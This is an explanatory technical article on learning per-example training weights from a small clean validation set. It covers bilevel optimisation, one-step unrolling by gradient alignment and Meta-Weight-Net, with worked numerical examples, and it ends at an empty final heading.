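# Learning sample weights from a small clean validation set: bilevel optimisation and one-step unrolling

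## Why weight training examples, and what does a small clean set add?

Sample reweighting is a machine learning technique for training a model on data of mixed quality. It gives each example a sample weight, a number that scales the example's influence on the model, whereas ordinary training weights all examples equally. A photograph with a wrong label might get a weight of zero, and a good photograph of something rare might get a large weight.

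Choosing the weights is hard because large datasets can have millions of examples, too many for people to grade one by one. One approach starts with a small clean set of examples that people have carefully checked. An algorithm then searches for the weights that give the trained model the lowest error on that set. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation (finding good weights) contains another (training the model). Solving it exactly takes far too much computation for neural networks, so the usual shortcut is to evaluate the weights after a single trial step of training.

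### How a classifier learns wrong labels

Take a classifier: a neural network that receives an image and outputs a probability for each class it might belong to. Its behaviour depends on its parameters θ, often millions of numbers. For training example i, the loss ℓ_i(θ) measures how badly the classifier does. The usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the example's label. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11; if p is 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training loss is the average over all N examples:

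L(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i ℓ_i(θ)

Training lowers this number in small steps. The gradient ∇ℓ_i(θ) lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Averaging the gradient over the whole training set at every step would be slow, and each step therefore uses a random handful of n examples, a mini-batch:

θ ← θ − α (1/n) Σ_i ∇ℓ_i(θ)

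Here α is the step size, and the sum runs over the mini-batch.

This procedure never checks whether a label is right, and a large network can memorise the wrong ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with a random one. An image network with about 1.6 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but it scored 9.78% on new images, about the same as guessing. With the true labels, the same network scored 85.75% on new images. When the researchers corrupted only some of the labels, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. This is overfitting, where the training loss falls to almost zero while the classifier gets worse on new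 images.

Networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise the rest, as *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found, so examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training. This can help identify them, but the signal is less clear for real errors than for random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared random label errors with errors that human annotators had made on the CIFAR images. Networks memorised the human errors more easily, apparently because people tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, where the wrong label is partly plausible.

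### Two rules that contradict each other

The natural remedy is to stop counting all examples equally. Give example i a weight w_i that is zero or more, and train on the weighted loss

L(θ; w) = Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ)

Weighting the training loss multiplies each example's gradient by its weight. A weight of zero removes the example, and doubling a weight has the same effect on the loss as adding a second copy of the example to the data. Equal weights of 1/N give the ordinary training loss.

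For years, the standard way to weight training examples was to compute each example's weight from its loss. Two established methods do this in opposite ways, one giving more weight to examples with high loss and the other to examples with low loss.

One reason to weight training examples is that some classes may be rare, even when the labels are correct. An object detector, which scans an image for things like cars and people, may examine 10,000 to 100,000 candidate locations per image, and only a few contain an object. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, cite object-to-background ratios on the order of 1 to 1,000. If p is the probability the model gives the correct class, a thousand easy background patches at p = 0.9 add up to a loss of about 105, while one badly missed object at p = 0.1 contributes only 2.3, so the background dominates the total.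 Weighting each class by the inverse of its frequency helps, but it treats easy and hard members of a class alike. Focal loss multiplies each loss by (1 − p)^γ, with γ = 2 working best in their experiments. The thousand easy patches then contribute about 1.05 in total and the missed object about 1.87. Hard-example mining also emphasises hard examples, but more crudely, by training on those with the highest loss and dropping the rest.

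Now suppose that the classes are balanced but some labels are wrong. A high loss then suggests a wrong label, so it makes sense to trust the examples with low loss. Self-paced learning does this with a threshold λ. It subtracts λ from the loss of every example it keeps, so example i contributes w_i(ℓ_i − λ) to the objective. The best choice is therefore w_i = 1 when ℓ_i is below λ and w_i = 0 when it is above. *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* (Kumar, Packer and Koller, 2010) proposed the rule to keep models with hidden variables from settling into poor solutions. The threshold rose during training until every example was included. Later work on wrong labels adopted the preference for low loss.

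Because p equals e^(−ℓ), the focal factor is also a function of the loss alone, (1 − e^(−ℓ))^γ, and the two rules can sit side by side. With γ = 2 and λ = 1:

| Probability given to the label | Loss | Focal weight | Self-paced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 | 0 |

Lin and colleagues described focal loss as playing the "opposite" role to a robust loss, which reduces the influence of outliers.

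Real datasets often have both rare classes and wrong labels. Suppose a driving dataset has thousands of cars and a few dozen ambulances, and some of the cars are mislabelled as ambulances. The classifier has seen few ambulances, so it gives the label "ambulance" a probability of p = 0.1 for a real ambulance. It gives the same probability for a mislabelled car, so both images have a loss of 2.30. The focal rule gives both a high weight, which amplifies the labelling mistake. The self-paced rule discards both, so it loses the ambulances. Tuning γ or λ cannot fix this, because any function of the loss alone gives the two images the same weight. Shu, Xie and colleagues pointed out in *Meta-Weight-Net* (2019) that tuning is a burden even in simpler cases, because somebody has to choose the shape of the rule and then its settings for each new dataset.

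### The case for a trusted reference

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) argued in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that correcting a biased training set is "inherently ill-defined" without a definition of unbiased data.

The training data alone can't determine the right weights for its examples. Suppose a tenth of the images labelled "ambulance" show white vans. If the annotators were careless, these images should get low weights. But if the labelling scheme counts private patient transport as an ambulance, they are valuable examples of an unusual kind and should get high weights. The images and labels are identical in both cases. Class proportions raise the same problem, because a training set with 1% ambulances is badly skewed if the finished system will face 10%, but fine if it will face 1%.

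This argument seems logically right, but assumptions about the errors can sometimes replace a clean set. If wrong labels are a minority and fall at random, low loss is a fair sign that a label is correct, and no clean set is needed. Ren and colleagues concede that stronger regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data, works surprisingly well on some synthetic noise. Their argument is strongest when the nature of the errors is unknown, or when the data contain both mislabelled and rare examples.

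The proposed method needs only a small set of examples with trustworthy labels and the class proportions that matter for the final evaluation. Many projects already have something like it, because datasets are commonly built from a small part with careful labels and a massive part with cheap ones. A classifier trained on the clean part alone would overfit badly because there are so few examples. The clean set instead guides training through the weights, while the large set still supplies most of the information.

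### The bilevel problem

Stated in symbols, the inner problem is ordinary training with the weights held fixed:

θ*(w) = the θ that minimises Σ_i w_i ℓ_i(θ)

The outer problem picks the weights. Write ℓ_j^clean for the loss on clean example j, of which there are M, far fewer than N:

w* = the w ≥ 0 that minimises (1/M) Σ_j ℓ_j^clean(θ*(w))

The weights affect the clean-set loss only through θ*(w), the parameters that training with those weights would produce. This indirect dependence causes nearly every difficulty with the method.

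The weights must not be negative, because minimising a negatively weighted loss pushes the classifier to do badly on that example, and training tends to become unstable. They usually also have to sum to one, since multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change the minimiser. For θ*(w) to be a well-defined function, the inner problem must have exactly one solution. Ivanova and Ablin (2023), in *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization*, guarantee this by assuming strong convexity, which roughly means a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Linear models with a small penalty on large parameters satisfy this assumption, but deep networks do not.

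### What the ideal weights look like

Under idealised conditions the bilevel problem has a known answer. Let μ be the distribution that the training examples come from and ν the target distribution, the one that the clean set represents. Ivanova and Ablin show that a best possible weighting is the density ratio

ω*(x) = ν(x) / μ(x)

where x stands for an image together with its label. An example gets a high weight if its kind is more common in the target than in the training data, and a low weight if it is less common.

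Weighting each training example by ν/μ is optimal. The μ cancels, so the weighted training loss becomes the target loss. Training on the weighted data therefore finds the parameters that minimise the target loss, so no other weighting can do better.

In the driving data, suppose for illustration that 1% of the training examples are correctly labelled ambulances, 1% are cars mislabelled as ambulances, and 98% are correctly labelled cars. The target is 10% ambulances and 90% cars, all correctly labelled. If the images within each group look alike in training and target, the ideal weights are 10 for the genuine ambulances, 0 for the mislabelled cars and about 0.92 for the rest. The genuine ambulances and the mislabelled cars therefore get the largest and smallest weights, even though they had the same loss.

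Statisticians have long used this ratio in importance sampling, and the result means that the bilevel problem has a sensible goal. The result requires that the training data contain every kind of example that occurs in the target, since weights cannot create missing ones, and that training and evaluation use the same loss. It also concerns whole distributions, whereas a real clean set is a finite sample, perhaps a thousand images. Probably none of these has an exact copy in the training set, so we cannot calculate the ratio by counting.

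In a toy experiment by Ivanova and Ablin, the training points come in equal numbers from two clusters, each with its own linear relation between inputs and output, and the evaluation points come only from the first cluster. A linear model trained with equal weights learns a compromise that fits neither cluster. Solving the bilevel problem exactly pushes most of the second cluster's weights close to zero and leaves the first cluster's nearly uniform, so the model recovers the first cluster's relation with a small error.

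### Why nobody solves it exactly

The toy problem is easy because a formula gives the best linear fit for any weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so finding θ*(w) requires training the network with the weights w, and training it again after even a small change to them. Ivanova and Ablin call the amount of computation "prohibitive".

Trial and error is impractical with one weight per example, so the search needs the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the clean-set loss with respect to every weight, taken through the training of θ. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, computed such derivatives by working backwards through an entire training run. One backward pass gives the derivatives for thousands of settings together, and they noted that these settings could include the weighting of the training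 data. The backward pass needs the parameters from every step. If one copy takes a gigabyte and training lasts tens of thousands of steps, storing them all takes tens of terabytes. They avoided this by running training in reverse to recompute the old parameters, storing only the few bits that rounding would otherwise lose. Each update of the settings still required a full training run. In one experiment they typically made 50 such updates, which was practical because each run lasted only 100 steps.

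Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2017), in *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization*, came closest to the later method in a test called data hyper-cleaning. They took 5,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and corrupted half of the labels. Another 5,000 correctly labelled images served as the clean set. They gave each training image a weight between 0 and 1, capped the total, and tuned the weights by hypergradient. They then discarded the images whose weight had fallen to zero and retrained a linear classifier on the remaining images plus the clean set. It reached 90.07% test accuracy, compared with 87.74% for training on all the data and 90.46% for training with perfect knowledge of which labels were wrong, so the learned weights closed most of the gap. The test was fairly easy, since the model was linear and the clean set was as large as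 the training set, and the researchers acknowledge that the set-up may not be realistic.

Two other forerunners did not differentiate through training. One of them, *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018), used reinforcement learning to train a "teacher" model that decides which examples in each mini-batch to keep. The teacher's reward depended on how quickly the "student" classifier reached a set accuracy on held-out data. That single reward comes at the end of a training run, after thousands of keep-or-drop decisions, so it gives little information about any one example.

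In *MentorNet*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a second network to weight each example based on its loss, its recent loss history, its label and the stage of training. They trained this network on a small set of examples marked as correctly or incorrectly labelled. It can therefore draw finer distinctions than a threshold on the loss, but it is trained to predict whether a label is correct rather than whether the example helps the classifier on clean data. A correctly labelled image of a car may still need a low weight if the training set already has thousands of them.

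Ren and colleagues still minimised the clean-set loss directly, but without a full training run to evaluate each choice of example weights. At every step of ordinary training, their algorithm takes one trial gradient step (a virtual update), uses its effect to adjust the example weights, and then discards it.

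## How does a single virtual update yield a weight for each example?

In the algorithm of Ren and colleagues, every example in the mini-batch starts with a weight of zero, so the virtual update leaves the parameters unchanged. For each example, the algorithm computes how fast the clean-set loss would change if that example's weight rose slightly above zero, and bases the example's real weight on that rate.

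### One training step, line by line

Each training step starts from the current parameters θ and runs as follows.

1. Draw a mini-batch of n training examples and another of m clean examples.
2. Run the classifier on the training batch and form the weighted loss Σ_i ε_i ℓ_i(θ). The ε_i are trial weights, all equal to zero.
3. Write the virtual update as a function of the trial weights: θ̂(ε) = θ − α Σ_i ε_i ∇ℓ_i(θ).
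4. Run the classifier on the clean batch with the parameters θ̂(ε), and average the losses. Call this average G(θ̂(ε)).
5. Differentiate G with respect to each trial weight at ε = 0, and move each weight one step of size β downhill: u_i = −β ∂G/∂ε_i.
6. Replace every negative u_i with zero.
7. Divide each result by their total, so that the weights w_i sum to one. If they are all zero, leave them at zero.
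8. Return to θ and take the real step: θ ← θ − α Σ_i w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ).

The zeros in step 2 are not a problem because the software keeps θ̂ as a formula in ε. Similarly, 5ε is zero at ε = 0 but has a slope of 5.

Ren and colleagues first considered searching for the trial weights that minimise the clean-set loss after the virtual update. That was still too slow, so step 5 takes only one gradient step. The real update can use any optimiser. In their image experiments they used momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, so the virtual update only roughly matched the real one.

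Each weight is used for only one step. When the same image comes up again, the algorithm computes a new weight from scratch, using the updated classifier and a batch with different images. Training this way takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

### The weight is a gradient alignment

The derivative in step 5 has a simple form. The weight ε_i affects the clean-set loss only by moving θ̂, and by step 3 it moves θ̂ at the rate −α∇ℓ_i(θ). The chain rule then gives

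∂G/∂ε_i = −α ∇G(θ̂) · ∇ℓ_i(θ)

At ε = 0, θ̂ is just θ, so

u_i = αβ ∇G(θ) · ∇ℓ_i(θ)

The dot product on the right is the gradient alignment of example i, written a_i below. It is positive if a small training step on example i would lower the clean-set loss, and negative if the step would raise it. The factor αβ is the same for every example and cancels in step 7, so the final weights are

w_i = max(a_i, 0) / Σ_k max(a_k, 0)

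Take a classifier with only two parameters, a mini-batch of three examples, and a clean gradient of (−1, −1).

| Training gradient | Alignment | After removing negatives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | 3 | 3 | 3/4 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |

The weighted gradient is (−2, −0.5). With α = 0.1, the real step moves the parameters by (0.2, 0.05). To first order, treating the loss as linear over this short step, the clean-set loss changes by (−1, −1) · (0.2, 0.05) = −0.25. Equal weights would give an average gradient of (−1, 1/3) and reduce the loss by only 0.067.

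Giving all the weight to the first example would do even better, with a fall of 0.3, so the rule isn't the greediest one for weights that sum to one. It shares the weight among all the helpful examples, which is probably wise because a step based on one example is noisy.

Alignment also depends on the length of the gradient. If the third gradient were twice as long, its alignment would double to 2. Examples that the classifier gets badly wrong tend to have long gradients, so the rule favours hard examples, as focal loss does, but only when their gradients point in a similar direction to the clean set's gradient.

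Because the dot product is symmetric, an example's alignment also indicates how much a training step on the clean examples would reduce that example's loss. Suppose we take one such step with α = 0.1. The parameters move by (0.1, 0.1), and the losses of the three training examples change by −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1, which are their alignments multiplied by −α. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) uses this symmetry to choose data for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). It trains briefly on the validation examples and measures how each candidate's loss changes, which avoids computing a separate gradient for every candidate.

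### Similar inputs times similar errors

For a network made of fully connected layers, the alignment splits into parts that are easier to interpret. Each layer multiplies its input h by a matrix of parameters. The gradient for that matrix combines two things: the input h, and an error signal e, which records how the loss would change if the layer's output changed. Ren and colleagues show that the alignment is then

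a_i = (1/m) Σ_j Σ_l (h_{j,l}^clean · h_{i,l}) (e_{j,l}^clean · e_{i,l})

The sums run over clean examples j and layers l. A training example gets a high weight when its layer inputs and errors are both similar to those of a clean example. If the inputs are similar but the errors point in opposite directions, the example counts as harmful.

This can separate the two images that no function of the loss could tell apart, the real ambulance and the car mislabelled as an ambulance, both with p = 0.1 for the label "ambulance". In the last layer of a two-class classifier, the error signal is the predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the other. Both images therefore have the error signal (0.1 − 1, 0.9 − 0) = (−0.9, 0.9). A clean ambulance with the same prediction has the same error signal, and its dot product with theirs is 1.62. A clean car with the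 same prediction has the error signal (0.1, −0.1), and the dot product is −0.18.

Suppose that the layer's inputs have a similarity of 1 for two vehicles of the same kind and 0 otherwise, and that the clean set is half ambulances and half cars. The real ambulance matches the clean ambulances, so its alignment is 1.62 / 2 = 0.81. The mislabelled car matches the clean cars, so its alignment is −0.09 and its weight is zero. A correctly labelled car has an alignment of only 0.01, because the classifier already classifies it well.

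The separation depends on the network representing ambulances and cars differently. If the layer's inputs were identical for all vehicles, the real ambulance and the mislabelled car would both score 0.72. So the weights can't be much better than the features the classifier has learned so far, which is a problem early in training.

In practice the sign of the alignment does seem informative. Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed very wide networks trained with squared error, where the alignment becomes a product of three factors: the training example's error, its similarity to the clean examples, and the errors on those clean examples. They recorded how the clean-set loss responded to each weight while training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. The derivatives pushed the weights of most correctly labelled images up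 and those of most mislabelled images down. They trained that network with their own weighting rule, which needs less computation, so the result is stronger evidence for the signal than for Ren and colleagues' algorithm as a whole.

### Why remove the negative weights?

The second example in the calculation has an alignment of −2, so to first order, giving it a weight of −0.1 would lower the clean-set loss by a further 0.02. The algorithm does not allow negative weights because they make training unstable.

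The instability arises because −log p can grow without limit, so when an example has a negative weight, the optimiser can lower the total training loss indefinitely by increasing that example's loss. *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) proves this for any non-negative loss with no upper limit. In its experiment on models that generate molecules, the training loss fell below zero and kept falling when below-average samples received negative weights, but stayed bounded in every other setting.

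*RIFT* (2026) adds that the derivative of the log loss with respect to p grows like 1/p, so it explodes as the model suppresses an example. This slightly overstates the danger for ordinary classifiers, because the output layer that turns scores into probabilities multiplies the derivative by p(1 − p), leaving 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. A milder problem remains, though. Ordinary training on an example stops by itself because 1 − p shrinks to zero as p approaches 1, whereas a negative weight pushes p towards 0, where 1 − p is largest.

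### What does normalising do to the step?

Without step 7, the weights would be the raw values αβ max(a_i, 0). With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the three examples would get 0.3, 0 and 0.1, and the real step would be 2.5 times shorter. The step length would also drift during training. If every gradient halved, the alignments would fall to a quarter, and the step would become eight times shorter instead of two. Ren and colleagues normalise to prevent the weights from changing the effective step size. They were also concerned that a method that looks only one step ahead would choose steps that are too cautious. Normalising also cancels β, so it needs no tuning.

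However, normalising removes information about how good the batch is overall. If the alignments are 0.01, −5 and −4, the first example gets a weight of 1 and the classifier takes a full step on an example that barely helps. If every alignment is negative, the weights are all zero, so the batch contributes nothing.

It also matters where the normalisation happens. Ren and colleagues normalise after differentiating. Du, Zhao and Li (2026), in *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection*, analyse the alternative of dividing by the sum of the weights inside the virtual update, which requires starting from weights above zero. The derivative with respect to w_i is then proportional to

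−(a_i − ā)

where ā is the weighted average alignment of the batch. An example now gains weight only if it beats the average. With alignments of 3, 2 and 1 and equal starting weights, the average is 2, so the third example loses weight even though training on it would lower the clean-set loss. Under Ren and colleagues' rule the same three examples get weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Du and colleagues argue that competition against the average tends to concentrate the weight on a few examples.

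### What the shortcut leaves out

Differentiating at ε = 0 scores each example as if it were the only one in the batch. Two identical copies of an image therefore get the same score, although the second helps less once the first has moved the parameters. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) starts from the same first-order score when choosing examples for a language model's batch, then subtracts a second term to account for the change in the validation gradient as the parameters move. This favours a more diverse batch.

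A larger omission appears when we compare the alignment with the true hypergradient of the bilevel problem. Das, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More*, give the formula for mixtures of training domains, and it has the same form for single examples:

∂G(θ*(w))/∂w_i = −∇G(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i(θ*)

Here θ* is the fully trained classifier and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. One-step unrolling evaluates the gradients at the current θ instead of θ* and replaces H⁻¹ with the constant α.

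The Hessian can change whether an example counts as helpful or harmful. Suppose that the three gradients from the table occurred at θ*, in a larger training set whose loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the first component of each gradient by 10, and the scores become 1.2, −1.1 and −0.8. The third example, which had a weight of 1/4, now counts as harmful. This happens because full training moves the parameters further in flat directions than in steep ones, whereas a single gradient step doesn't account for curvature. Das and colleagues show that one-step weights can settle on the wrong value even in a very simple problem.

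### What does the convergence proof guarantee?

Ren and colleagues prove two results about the clean-set loss G. First, if α is small enough, G never rises from one step to the next, whatever the training batches. Second, over T steps, the smallest expected value of ‖∇G(θ)‖², the squared length of the clean gradient, is at most C/√T for some constant C. So at some step the classifier gets close to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. The bound shrinks slowly, since making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps.

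The proof of the first result is short. Assume that G is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Then a move Δ changes G by at most

∇G · Δ + (L/2)‖Δ‖²

The proof uses the update Δ = −(α/n) Σ_i max(a_i, 0) ∇ℓ_i. Since ∇G · ∇ℓ_i is a_i, the first term equals −(α/n) Σ_i max(a_i, 0)², which is never positive. The second term, a penalty for curvature, scales with α², so the first term outweighs it if α is small enough and no training gradient is longer than some constant σ.

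Ren and colleagues give the limit on α as 2n/(Lσ²), where n is the batch size, but this is too large. Their proof bounds the squared length of a sum of n vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which fails when the vectors point the same way. Restoring the missing factor of n gives 2/(Lσ²). The limit can't grow with n because a batch of n identical examples produces exactly the same step as a single example.

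A more serious gap is that the proof leaves out the normalisation in step 7. Suppose the clean-set loss is θ²/2 and θ is 0.01, near the minimum. The batch holds one training example with a gradient of 1, so its alignment is 0.01. With α = 0.1, the update in the proof lowers θ by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the loss falls. The actual algorithm raises the weight to 1 and moves θ to −0.09, which makes the loss 81 times as large. Normalised steps don't shrink as the alignments do, so the guarantee that the loss never rises doesn't apply to them for a fixed α. Ren and colleagues reduced α in stages during their image experiments, which limits this overshooting.

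The proof also assumes that each step uses the entire clean set, and that the clean examples are part of the training set. The second assumption matters because the clean examples' average alignment with the clean gradient is ‖∇G‖², so if that gradient isn't zero, at least one of them must have a positive alignment. That example eventually appears in a training batch and moves the classifier. With 50,000 training images and batches of 100, any given clean image appears only about once in 500 steps, and the constant C grows as these appearances become rarer.

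### A critical point is not a bilevel solution

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result concerns the wrong target. The bilevel problem is to find the best classifier that weighted training can produce, and the clean gradient is usually not zero at that classifier.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two training examples, with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 2)²/2, and the clean-set loss is (θ − 3)²/2. Training to completion with weights that sum to one gives some θ between 0 and 2. No weighting can therefore reach the critical point of the clean-set loss, θ = 3. The bilevel solution is θ = 2, with all the weight on the second example, and the slope of the clean-set loss there is −1.

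If the one-step algorithm starts at θ = 0, it approaches 2, the correct answer. If it starts at 2.5, both alignments are negative, so both weights are zero and θ never moves. But θ = 2.5 is not a critical point, and full training would not produce it with any choice of weights.

If the clean example is added to the training set, as the proof assumes, the classifier can reach θ = 3. The bilevel solution also moves there, by putting all the weight on the clean example. In general, if the weights are free and the training set contains the clean set, no weighting achieves a lower clean-set loss than putting all the weight on the clean set. When the clean set is small, this brings back the overfitting that the weights were meant to avoid. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, networks trained only on the clean images did far worse than the reweighted ones. The theorem can't explain this difference,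 because plain gradient descent on the clean set would also satisfy it.

The bilevel problem itself has guarantees under stricter conditions. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018) proves that differentiating through only the last step of the inner training can lead to an exact stationary point, where the true hypergradient is zero. The conditions include a long inner training run, whereas Ren and colleagues take one step before changing the weights. The paper also gives an example that violates just one of the conditions, in which the method fails to converge to a stationary point. Ivanova and Ablin similarly recover the bilevel solution when θ moves much faster than the weights, but convergence is then slow.

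Reaching a critical point does not rule out memorising wrong labels, as Zhang, Holtz and colleagues point out. A large network that has fitted every label in the training set, right and wrong, has also fitted the labels of the clean images in that set. Its clean-set loss is therefore close to zero, and so is the clean gradient, which is all the theorem requires.

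## What does a weighting network add, and how is it trained?

Ren and colleagues' algorithm recomputes every weight at each step and normalises the weights within the batch, so the same image can get very different weights at different steps. In the three-example calculation, the first example's alignment of 3 gave it a weight of 3/4. In a batch with two examples whose alignments were 9 and 12, it would get 3/24, or 1/8, even though its own alignment was still 3.

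Shu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and plotted how much such weights changed for ten mislabelled images from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. Under Ren and colleagues' rule, the changes swung between roughly −0.05 and 0.075. Under their own method, the changes stayed between about −0.006 and 0.002 and gradually died away. Stability matters because a mislabelled image that briefly gets a large weight pushes the classifier the wrong way, but stability alone proves little, since constant weights would be stable but useless.

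The recomputed weights also can't be reused. Each one depends on a single example's gradient at one training step, so evidence that one image is mislabelled doesn't help weight another, and the weights for a new dataset have to be computed from scratch.

### A learned function from loss to weight

Shu and colleagues' answer, Meta-Weight-Net, learns a function that turns any example's loss into a weight. The function is a very small neural network. It has one input (the loss), one hidden layer of 100 units, and one output, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Written out, it is

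w(ℓ; φ) = sigmoid(d + Σ_k b_k max(0, a_k ℓ + c_k))

with k running over the 100 units. Its parameters φ are the numbers a_k, b_k, c_k and d, 301 in all, compared with 50,000 separate weights for a training set the size of CIFAR-10. Every example in every batch now contributes evidence about the same 301 numbers.

A network of this kind can imitate either focal loss or self-paced learning. Shu and colleagues stress that a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any continuous function. A reviewer of their paper objected that this theorem is not very informative about a network with a fixed number of units, and suggested that the best weighting function may simply be easy to fit. Results in the paper's appendix support the reviewer. Shu and colleagues tried six network shapes, from one layer of 200 units to three layers of 10, and on each of six tasks the best and worst shapes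 differed in accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### The three updates

Each training step updates the classifier virtually, then the weighting network, then the classifier for real. The virtual update is

θ̂(φ) = θ − α (1/n) Σ_i w(ℓ_i; φ) ∇ℓ_i(θ)

The second update moves φ downhill on the clean-set loss G, measured after the virtual update:

φ_new = φ − β ∇_φ G(θ̂(φ))

The third returns to θ and takes the real step with the new weights:

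θ ← θ − α (1/n) Σ_i w(ℓ_i; φ_new) ∇ℓ_i(θ)

In pseudocode:

```
repeat for each training step:
    draw a training batch and a clean batch
    loss[i] = loss of training example i at θ
    w[i]    = net(loss[i]; φ)              # loss enters as a fixed number
    θ_hat   = θ − α · mean(w[i] · grad loss[i])      # a function of φ
    φ       = φ − β · d(clean loss at θ_hat)/dφ
    w[i]    = net(loss[i]; φ)              # recomputed with the new φ
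    θ       = θ − α · mean(w[i] · grad loss[i])      # starts from θ
```

The weight must be held fixed during the θ step. It depends on the loss, which depends on θ, so a naive implementation would also differentiate the weight with respect to θ. The classifier could then lower its training loss by getting an example more wrong. If the weight were sigmoid(−ℓ), for instance, an example with a loss of 2 would contribute 0.12 × 2 = 0.24 to the weighted total, while one with a loss of 3 would contribute only 0.047 × 3 = 0.14.

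Unlike Ren and colleagues' trial weights, φ carries over from one step to the next, and each batch only nudges it.

### What moves φ?

The derivative of the clean-set loss with respect to each weight has the same form as in Ren and colleagues' algorithm, here −(α/n)a_i. Multiplying it by the slope of the weight function and summing over the batch gives

φ_new = φ + (αβ/n) Σ_i a_i ∇_φ w(ℓ_i; φ)

The alignment a_i now uses the clean gradient at θ̂, which differs from θ because the weights are no longer zero. The other factor is the slope of the weight function, which gives the direction in φ that raises example i's weight fastest. Each example therefore pushes φ in that direction if its alignment is positive, and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

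Take the same three examples, with alignments 3, −2 and 1, and give them losses of 0.5, 2 and 1. To keep the arithmetic short, replace the network with a single parameter, so that the weight is sigmoid(φℓ), and start at φ = 0. All three weights are then 0.5. The slope of the weight with respect to φ is ℓ/4, or 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25. Treating the clean gradient as unchanged by the virtual step, the sum is

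3(0.125) − 2(0.5) + 1(0.25) = −0.375

So φ falls, and high-loss examples lose weight. The second example has the largest effect on the update to φ, although its alignment isn't the largest, because the weight of a high-loss example changes most with φ.

With α = 0.1 and β = 1, φ moves only to −0.0125 and the weights become 0.498, 0.494 and 0.497, whereas Ren and colleagues' rule immediately gave 3/4, 0 and 1/4. If later batches show the same pattern and φ reaches −1, the weights will be 0.38, 0.12 and 0.27. After normalising, the harmful example still has about 16% of the total. A step with those weights would lower the clean-set loss by about 0.15 to first order, compared with 0.067 for equal weights and 0.25 for Ren and colleagues' weights. The weighting network makes less progress on this batch than Ren and colleagues' rule, but it learns a rule that holds across batches.

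The released code divides the weights by their sum in both the virtual and the real update, a step the formulas leave out. Du and colleagues derive the φ update for this case. As with separate weights, a_i − ā replaces a_i, and the sum of the weights replaces n. In the example, the average alignment ā is 2/3, and φ falls about five times as fast as it does without normalisation. Normalisation can also change the direction of the update. If all three alignments were 1, the unnormalised sum would be 0.875, so φ would rise and shift the balance towards the high-loss example, although it is no more useful than the others. With normalisation, the sum is zero and φ doesn't change, which is clearly better.

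The weighting network's step size, β, sets how fast φ changes, and normalising doesn't cancel it. Shu and colleagues write that normalising effectively does, but that holds for Ren and colleagues' rule, not for the weighting network. Their experiments used β = 10⁻⁵ for imbalanced classes and 10⁻³ for wrong labels.

### What curves does it learn?

Meta-Weight-Net has no built-in rule for whether a high loss should raise or lower an example's weight, so the shape of the function it learns is a test of the approach. Shu and colleagues plotted this function in three settings.

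The same code learned opposite weighting curves on imbalanced and noisy versions of CIFAR. When the labels are correct but the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, the curve rises with the loss, as in focal loss. High-loss images there tend to come from rare classes, and training on them lowers the loss on a clean set with equal classes. With 40% uniform label noise the curve falls, as in self-paced learning, because high-loss images are now mostly mislabelled and their gradients point away from the clean set's.

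The third setting was Clothing1M, a set of a million photographs from shopping websites in 14 categories. The labels come from the sellers' text and contain many errors, so 7,000 images with checked labels served as the clean set. The learned weight rises with loss at small losses and falls at larger ones. Shu and colleagues interpret this to mean that moderately hard images are useful for training the classifier, while very high losses usually mean wrong labels. Focal loss, self-paced learning and the one-parameter weight in the example above cannot express this shape.

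The rising and falling curves are both fairly shallow. On Clothing1M, the weight stays roughly between 0.45 and 0.55 across the whole range of losses. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, the training images' weights lay between about 0.35 and 0.52, and nearly all the largest ones belonged to correctly labelled images. Meta-Weight-Net reduces the influence of wrong labels without removing it, since a mislabelled image at the bottom of that range still counts for about two thirds as much as a correct one at the top.

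### The convergence theorems prove very little

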